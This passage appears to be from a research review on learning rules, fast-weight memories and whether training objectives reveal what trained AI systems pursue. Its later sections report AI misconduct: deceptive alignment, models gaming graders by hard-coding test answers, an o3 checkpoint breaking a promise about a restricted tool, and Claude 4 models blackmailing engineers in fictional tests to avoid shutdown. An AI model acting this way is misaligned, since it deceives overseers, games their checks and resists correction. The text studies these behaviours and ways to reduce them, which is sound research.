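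Suppose the new decoder uses only the first of two neurons, giving them weights of (1, 0), while the animal's internal model has weights of (0.5, 0.87). To move the cursor further, reinforcement learning raises only the first neuron's activity on average, but supervised learning raises the second neuron's activity more than the first's. Both reduce the error, so the direction in which the animal's activity changed would reveal which rule it was using, but an improvement in performance wouldn't.

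In simulations of this experiment, Portes and colleagues compared the observed changes in activity with those each rule predicted, and usually identified the right rule. They could estimate the internal model well enough from activity recorded before the decoder changed. The test failed for supervised learning once the internal model matched the new decoder, and it was unreliable when the noise in the network was confined to very few dimensions. They also misidentified reinforcement learning when strong feedback about the cursor drove the neurons. In a real animal, experimenters might need to record many neurons for a long time, and several brain areas could be learning at once by different rules.

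## Do trained sequence models contain learning rules with objectives of their own?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Some models also have a second set of weights, called fast weights, that change with every token the model processes. They change according to a local learning rule that engineers specified, so nobody has to infer the rule from recordings.

The fast weights form a matrix S that serves as a short-term memory. For each token, the model's fixed weights produce three lists of numbers, called a key k, a value v and a query q. The key works like an address, and the value is the content to store there. Multiplying S by the key gives the read-out Sk, the content currently stored at that address. The query is the address the model looks up, so the layer's output is Sq.

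### Two rules and their objectives

The simplest rule adds each new pair to the memory:

S ← S + vkᵀ

The entry of vkᵀ in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ, so each fast weight changes by the product of two activities, as in Hebb's rule. A layer with this rule performs linear attention. The update is a step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on

−v·Sk

This loss falls as the read-out grows in the direction of v. It has no minimum, because a larger read-out always scores better.

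The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960, corrects an error instead:

S ← S − b(Sk − v)kᵀ

The fixed weights set the write strength b for each token, usually between 0 and 1. The update is a gradient step of size b on ½|Sk − v|², which is lowest when the read-out Sk equals v. The rule is local if each output unit can send its own error to its synapses and b is a broadcast signal.

Suppose a model writes the values 1, 1 and 3 in turn to the same key, where the key has length 1 and b is 1. Under the additive rule, the read-out is 1, then 2, then 5. Under the delta rule, it is always the latest value: 1, then 1, then 3.

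Many recent models also apply weight decay to S before each write. Irie and Gershman (2025) show in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that this again adds a squared penalty to the loss. The additive rule's loss then has a minimum, but the read-out at that minimum does not equal v. With 10% decay, for example, repeatedly writing the value 1 moves the read-out toward 10.

Their list of rules and losses also includes a version of Oja's rule. Unlike the original, this version is an exact gradient of the reconstruction error, up to a constant, because it replaces the neuron's output with v, which comes from the fixed weights and doesn't depend on S.

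### Designing a model from its inner objective

Fast weights of this kind date from the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber trained one network to program the weights of another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is the same idea, apart from a normalisation step. An ordinary transformer stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention compresses them into S, whose size is fixed.

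Linear attention has limited capacity because stored pairs interfere unless their keys are at right angles to each other, and a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 such keys. In a retrieval test with 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs.

Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule so that a model could replace old associations. In small language models with 40 million parameters, it reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word (lower is better), from 38.3 to 35.5, while an ordinary transformer scored 34.1. When a larger model's memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next, perplexity was above 260 with the additive rule and 29.4 with the delta rule. This fits the two rules' objectives, since only the delta rule's objective has a minimum.

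According to *MDN* (2026), the delta rule was hard to compute efficiently until 2024, when researchers found a way to process text in chunks. Gated DeltaNet then added decay to the rule. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the key decay at different rates, so a model can keep some features while clearing others.

In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) turn the choice of inner objective into a design method called MIRAS. The designer chooses the memory's structure, loss, forgetting penalty and optimiser. They found that almost all existing models used either the inner product or squared error as the loss. One of their new models, Yaad, uses the Huber loss, which limits the correction for large errors. With a limit of 1, an error of 10 has the same effect as an error of 1, so a single odd token can't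 overwrite much of the memory. They report that some of their models outperform transformers and other recurrent models on language modelling, reasoning and recall.

Titans, an earlier architecture that also fits this scheme, replaces the matrix S with a small neural network. The model trains this network by gradient descent with momentum and decay as it processes its input. If the network has more than one layer, the update needs backpropagation and is no longer local.

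Independent evidence on Titans is limited. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the original results hard to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a small version on 10 to 50 facts. The memory fitted all of them, but free-form questions retrieved only 0–40% of them. That paper promotes a rival method and the test was small, but it shows that a memory can do well on its inner objective even when the facts it stores are hard to retrieve.

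The delta rule can also corrupt what it stored earlier, because its objective covers only the latest token. Suppose a model stores 1 at the key (1, 0) and then 0 at the key (0.6, 0.8), with b = 1. The second write makes the second read-out correct but lowers the first from 1 to 0.64, because the keys overlap. The matrix (1, −0.75) would fit both pairs exactly.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a layer that finds this kind of solution. At every token it minimises the total squared error over everything read so far, giving older tokens less weight, plus a small penalty on large weights. They trained several models with 1 billion parameters on the same data and tuned the learning rate for each. These are their average scores, in per cent, on tasks that require finding information earlier in the text and on reasoning tasks that need a long context:

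| Model | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (additive rule with decay) | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| DeltaNet | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 | 44.8 |
| MesaNet | 41.8 | 45.0 |
| Transformer | 52.3 | 45.5 |

Solving the inner problem fully gave a small gain over the delta rule but took up to 30 solver steps per token. On recall, the gap between MesaNet and the transformer was about eight times as large as MesaNet's lead over DeltaNet. A fixed-size memory, however well optimised, may be unable to hold everything a transformer stores.

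### Does the inner objective explain what the memory does?

In these models the update has an exact objective, but the rest of the network may not depend on that objective being met. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, trained models from scratch with the sign of every inner update reversed, so that the updates raised the memory's loss instead of lowering it. The reversed language model had a perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version. The reversed image classifier had an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 79.3% for the normal version.

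Both models used the inner product as their inner loss. Reversing the update is then the same as replacing v with −v, and the fixed weights that produce v can learn the opposite sign. So whether the memory minimises or maximises the loss is a matter of convention in these models.

The same argument doesn't work for squared error. With b = 1, a reversed delta rule turns a read-out of r into 2r − v. Writing 1, 1 and 3 in turn would give read-outs of −1, −3 and −9, and changing the sign of v would give 1, 3 and 9. The stored content doubles at each step, so the read-out would keep growing unless strong decay held it back. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but haven't tested this. The reversal may not, because Titans uses squared error.

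They also found that taking more inner gradient steps than in training lowered the inner loss but made predictions worse. Their explanation is that the rest of the network had learned to work with a memory that took fewer steps. MesaNet's predictions got worse with fewer solver steps than in training, but this doesn't show that the lower inner loss had helped, because using fewer steps also created a mismatch with training.

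Some versions of the delta rule are useful because they don't reduce their loss much. When v is 0, an update with b equal to 1 erases the content at a key. If b is close to 2, the update overshoots and almost exactly reverses the content's sign, so the squared error barely changes. A model could use these reversals to track whether a symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) links values of b between 1 and 2 to this kind of state tracking.

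### Can an ordinary transformer learn a learning rule?

A language model given a few solved problems in its prompt can often solve the next one, although its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. Most transformers have no matrix S and no built-in update formula, so if they use a learning rule for this, training must have produced it.

In 2023 von Oswald and others showed how linear attention could perform gradient descent on a regression problem. In Irie and Gershman's description of the construction, each token contains an input x and its correct answer y. The fixed weights copy x into the key and the query, and put the error of an initial linear model into the value. Adding the products of values and keys then gives the gradient of the squared error over all the examples, up to sign.

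Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the initial model always answers 0, and the step size is 0.1. One gradient step raises the model's weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so its answer for x = 3 is 3. Linear attention multiplies each y by its x and by the query, adds the products, and scales the sum by the step size. This gives the same answer, 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. The correct answer is 6. A second layer that starts from the remaining errors raises the answer to 4.5.

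The same additive update has two objectives. It descends −v·Sk for the memory S, but for the regression model that the fixed weights implement, it descends the squared error, which, unlike −v·Sk, has a minimum. We can read only the first objective from the layer's equations, because the second depends on what the trained weights put into the keys and values.

The construction shows only that a transformer could do this. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence that training leads to it. Von Oswald and others found that transformers trained on regression problems approximated gradient descent and could learn to correct for the curvature of the loss. Akyürek and others found that such transformers could imitate gradient descent or ridge regression, which solves the problem directly with a penalty on large weights. Ahn and others proved that the best solution for linear attention is one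 step of preconditioned gradient descent, which is steepest descent under a metric other than the Euclidean one.

The researchers tested all these models on the same kind of regression problem they were trained on. In-context learning alone also isn't evidence of gradient descent. Irie and Gershman point out that an older type of recurrent network had learned to do regression in context by 2001, and that predicting text one word at a time naturally rewards learning from earlier text.

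### Evidence from pretrained language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that language models train on ordinary text, not on lists of solved regression problems. They also compared the construction with the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B. The construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the model's matrices had far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates that represent the tokens would fill the construction's matrices with nonzero values without changing linear attention's output.

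The order of the examples provides a better test, because gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied much more across orders than they did after fine-tuning, even with versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This is strong evidence against an exact match with batch gradient descent, but weaker evidence against a rough approximation that gives some positions in the prompt more weight.

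They also fine-tuned the model with gradient descent on the examples from the prompt, and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. The two methods overlapped less with each other than in-context learning runs did when the same examples were put in different orders. However, most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little overlap with each other.

These results make it unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, as some researchers had claimed. They don't rule out gradient descent on a smaller model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tested only a few likely locations for such a model, since trying every subset of the weights is computationally infeasible. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

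Whether trained sequence models contain learning rules with objectives of their own is still an open question. *Context Collapse* presents two rival accounts of in-context learning. The model may perform gradient descent, or it may use the examples to identify the task and then apply what it has already learned about that task. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may classify in context by a form of gradient descent that uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between examples.

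Some indirect evidence comes from letting models update their real weights as they read. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that this reduced the loss over a document by 5–20% for models with ordinary attention and for diffusion language models, but by under 1% for models that include linear attention layers. The paper's explanation is that the memory in linear attention already adapts the model to the document. If so, ordinary attention doesn't fully substitute for gradient updates, even if it contains a learning rule. But the models may also differ in other ways that affect how much they gain.

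### Inner objectives and outside goals

In a model such as MesaNet, the designers chose the form of the inner objective, which is to make the read-out for each key match its value. Training determines which keys and values the fixed weights produce. Von Oswald and colleagues describe training as discovering the inner objectives but not the optimisers. When a transformer learns to do regression by gradient descent, training has to produce the optimiser too, so finding the objective requires experiments on the trained model.

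Irie and Gershman note that researchers call such an inner objective a mesa-objective, a term the safety literature also uses for goals that a trained system might pursue. But the delta rule's target is a list of numbers that the network itself produces, and the objective doesn't refer to anything outside the network, such as winning a game or helping a user. Researchers have used DeltaNet for language modelling, image generation and playing video games, always with the same squared error as its inner objective. So we can't tell from the update equation for a game-playing agent's memory whether the agent is trying to win.

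## Does the objective implied by training tell us what the trained system pursues?

The equation for an agent's fast weights doesn't show whether the agent is trying to win. The updates to its ordinary weights seem to be a better guide because they depend on winning, and they can even determine behaviour that the stated loss leaves open. But the objective these updates imply is a function of the weights, calculated on the training data, while a learned goal also concerns what the system does in other situations.

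### Where the update rule settles behaviour

Suppose a linear neuron has two weights and a single training example, with inputs of 2 and 1 and a correct output of 5. Every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 has zero loss. If both weights start at zero and the steps are small, gradient descent changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂, because w₁'s input is twice as large, and stops at (2, 1). Sign descent, the idealised form of Adam, changes both at the same speed and stops at about (1.67, 1.67).

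On a new input of (1, −1), the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The update rule explains this difference. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and sign descent finds the one whose larger weight is as small as possible. The loss can't explain it, because every possible output is produced by some point on the zero-loss line. The starting point also matters. From (1, 0), gradient descent stops at (2.2, 0.6), and the neuron outputs 1.6 instead of 1.

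The limits that AdamW and Muon place on the weights can affect large models in the same way. But we can infer the linear neuron's behaviour from a fact about its weights only because the formula connecting them is so simple. Nobody can yet infer the goals of a model with billions of weights from such a fact.

### Two goals with the same reward

The agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin is a similar case. Let a be the strength of its pull towards the coin and b the strength of its pull towards the right. In training the coin is always on the right, so suppose the agent heads right with probability σ(a + b). The expected reward then has the same slope in a and b, so gradient ascent raises both equally and b − a never changes. When the coin is on the left, the agent heads right with probability σ(b − a). If a starts at 0 and b at 1, that probability stays at 73% however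 good the agent becomes at the training levels. Replacing expected reward with GRPO's implied objective would change only the speed of learning.

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. published experiments on goal misgeneralisation in 2022. Højmark et al. mention a similar case in supervised learning, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Developers can often fix such problems by adding training cases where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. For example, adding a level with the coin on the left would raise a and lower b.

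Even when training distinguishes the intended goal from a simpler one, an agent may take a while to learn the intended goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have seemed to be pursuing the corner. The paper's theory predicts this kind of progression, from simple policies that miss much of the available reward to complex ones that miss little.

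### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and others, calls a trained network that searches for good actions a mesa-optimiser, and the objective guiding its search a mesa-objective. The paper argues that search could emerge because it copes with varied tasks and takes less space than storing a separate response for every situation. Training selects such a network for its performance on the training data. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same performance there, selecting for performance does not favour the one the designers intended.

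The main concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training as a means to some other goal. According to the paper, this requires the system to care about outcomes beyond the current update, understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect that threat to end. Good behaviour then protects its mesa-objective, the objective it has learned, until training is over.

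One reply is that a network may contain no search and no separate standard, just many habits that different contexts trigger. This weakens the case for mesa-optimisers more than the case for misplaced goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes much the same argument without assuming any search. It analyses cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it, but its influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

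The behaviour of current models fits this looser picture better. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that write the expected test answers directly into their code or play down problems to score well. Redwood calls this misalignment somewhat incoherent, though it increasingly resembles a consistent motive to do well in training and evaluations.

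### Does a system trained on reward want reward?

In 2022 Alex Turner questioned the assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to pursue reward. In policy gradient methods, reward is a number that scales an update, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. These computations needn't represent reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a pattern that makes a robot grab any rubbish in the centre of its view. Rewards for tidying up could strengthen this pattern without giving the robot any interest in rewards.

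Turner's argument depends on what the agent tries during training. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy that earns the most reward assume that the learner explores widely enough. If an agent has never taken control of its own reward signal, training has never reinforced that action. The agent may understand that taking control would bring enormous reward and still not want to, much as someone can know that a drug is addictive and decline to try it.

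Critics replied that people are poor evidence, because reinforcement learning is only part of what happens in a brain. They also pointed out that engineers can build agents that explicitly plan for predicted reward. The comparison with drugs may also fit language models badly. These models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, so they can guess what a grader will reward without ever having taken control of the grader, and training can then reinforce the guessing. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should influence which motivations a model tries out, because reward can act only on those.

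Turner claims that reward doesn't have to become the trained system's goal, but it still might. We can't tell how often it does from the update formula, because the formula is the same whether or not reward becomes the goal.

### An experiment that separates the two

Developers can't rule out reward-seeking just by adding training cases in which the candidate goals disagree. Suppose a is now the system's pull towards what the developers intend, and b its pull towards what the grader rewards. Training strengthens both when the two goals agree. When they disagree, the update raises b and lowers a, because the grader scores the answer. More training can therefore increase b relative to a but never reduce it, unless the developers correct the grader.

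Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader by training two copies on different synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and the company's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that pursues what the grader rewards should write different code in the two cases.

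An earlier version of the method described only one party's preferences, and it failed. For example, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it was trained to please.

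They then tested checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average, while preferences among the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

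| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it received any documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they made honesty more salient in general.

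This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward, but weaker evidence about any goal it had. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how tasks are scored. For example, a model can habitually skip difficult tests without considering its grader. But reward hacking and reward-seeking often occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to hack its rewards, the grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points.

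The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 come from different developers and were trained differently, so this result doesn't contradict the finding for o3, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

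### A mathematics of which traits spread

If no objective reveals the learned goal, a theory could instead predict which traits training makes more common. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question mention the grader. Those answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40%. Suppose also that each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + η(reward − average reward). The share of answers that mention the grader then changes by

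η × Cov(trait, reward) = η × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05η

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The same covariance drives an animal's choices under a covariance rule. If only 1% of answers have the trait, the change falls to about 0.002η, and if none do, it is zero.

Training can spread a trait that doesn't cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates training in which the reward depends on a hidden measure of each answer's quality. Each answer also has or lacks a trait that correlates with quality. Traits with a positive correlation spread, those with a negative correlation declined, and a trait that no answer displayed did not change. The changes closely matched the Price equation.

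For small steps, the principle extends to any update. If T is how common a trait is at a given setting of the weights, and F is the expected update, then T changes at the rate

F · ∇T

This requires no symmetry test, because F need not be the gradient of any function. T can also describe behaviour outside the training data. For the coin agent, F points along (1, 1), while the slope of the trait "heads right when the coin is on the left" points along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so the trait never changed.

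In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They want to use these measurements to settle debates about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

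Applying the Price equation to training is the closest counterpart to deriving an objective from a plasticity rule, since both start from the update and work out what it increases. But Hebb's rule and the input statistics yield a function that holds at every setting of the weights, whereas the covariance between a trait and reward holds only for the current model and changes as the model does. If the covariance is measured again at every step, the Price equation can account for a trait's history after the fact, but a long-range forecast needs a further assumption about how the covariance will change.

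*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue for one such forecast, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

An even simpler model shows how such a line can arise. In each of K equally common environments, let a system use a habit specific to that environment, use a general strategy, or fail. The habit and the strategy both earn the full reward. The system chooses options in proportion to their weights, which are h for each habit, g for the general strategy and a fixed 1 for failure. If policy gradient acts on the logarithms of h and g, each habit learns in one environment while the general strategy learns in all K, and the quantity

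1/h − 1/(Kg)

stays constant during training. Suppose h starts at 0.1 and g at 0.001. With 10 environments, the habits take over and g rises only to 0.0011. With 1,000 environments, the general strategy takes over and h rises only to 0.11. The switch comes at K = 100, the ratio of the starting weights.

However, the model doesn't specify what the general strategy is. A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants would usually count as a general strategy too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of related motivations plausible. In the simple model, if two general strategies always earn the same reward, the one with the larger starting weight wins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*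 also finds that initial advantages grow during training, and the group focuses on the state of a model before reinforcement learning begins.

### What carries over from alignment training

Anthropic's researchers found that the starting point mattered for some Claude 4 models, which had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, rather than to training that rewarded it or to spread from training on other tasks. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model had tools and faced a dilemma of its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from stories about badly behaved AIs. Like the coin agent's b − a, this tendency survived because training barely affected it.

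They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in the examples also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so its actions alone can't account for the difference.

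The most efficient data looked quite unlike the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

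In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it didn't test whether the benefits would survive rewards for cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that they would.

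In all the fine-tuning experiments, the stated objective was to predict the training text. The formula F · ∇T applies to them too, and it implies that the advice data moved the weights in a direction that also reduced blackmail. But identifying that direction would require measuring it in the model. Kutasov and colleagues found the best data by trying many versions, and they say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work.

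### Forecasting goals or testing for them

Apollo Research has moved its main effort from evaluations to theory. It argued in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that evaluations can't tell us what the next generation of models will do. Tests of current models also have weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and chose the answer they inferred would pass the test. With a theory of training, developers could predict a dangerous model before it exists and identify which part of the training to change.

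*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) objects that Darwinian accounts of what happens inside a network leave too much undefined, since their predictions vary greatly depending on what is being selected. If training selects whole policies, it favours those that seek reward in every episode. If it selects parts of policies, a part could gain by earning reward only when the model does what that part promotes.

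Inoculation prompting shows why it is hard in practice to infer what a model pursues from its training objective. Developers who use this technique tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that cheating counts as following instructions and doesn't strengthen a wish to game the grader. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the technique might still strengthen that wish but tie it to certain environments. The model produces the same answers and receives the same rewards in both cases, and Puria argues that alignment researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

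Chance may also limit forecasts of what a trained system will pursue. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have feelings, while others produced a party loyalist or a model that simply declared its answers perfect. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a self-chosen reward allows far more drift than a program that checks answers. But when many behaviours can satisfy a reward, a theory of the average update may at best give the odds of each outcome.

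The argument for testing is currently stronger. Researchers can use theory to identify differences that training won't remove, such as b − a, and to suggest which traits are likely to spread, but they haven't shown that it can predict a system's goal in advance. To test theory fairly, they would measure at an early checkpoint how much better grader-directed answers score than other answers. They would then publish a prediction of how strongly the final model will follow its grader, including on tasks outside the training set, and finish the run to check it.
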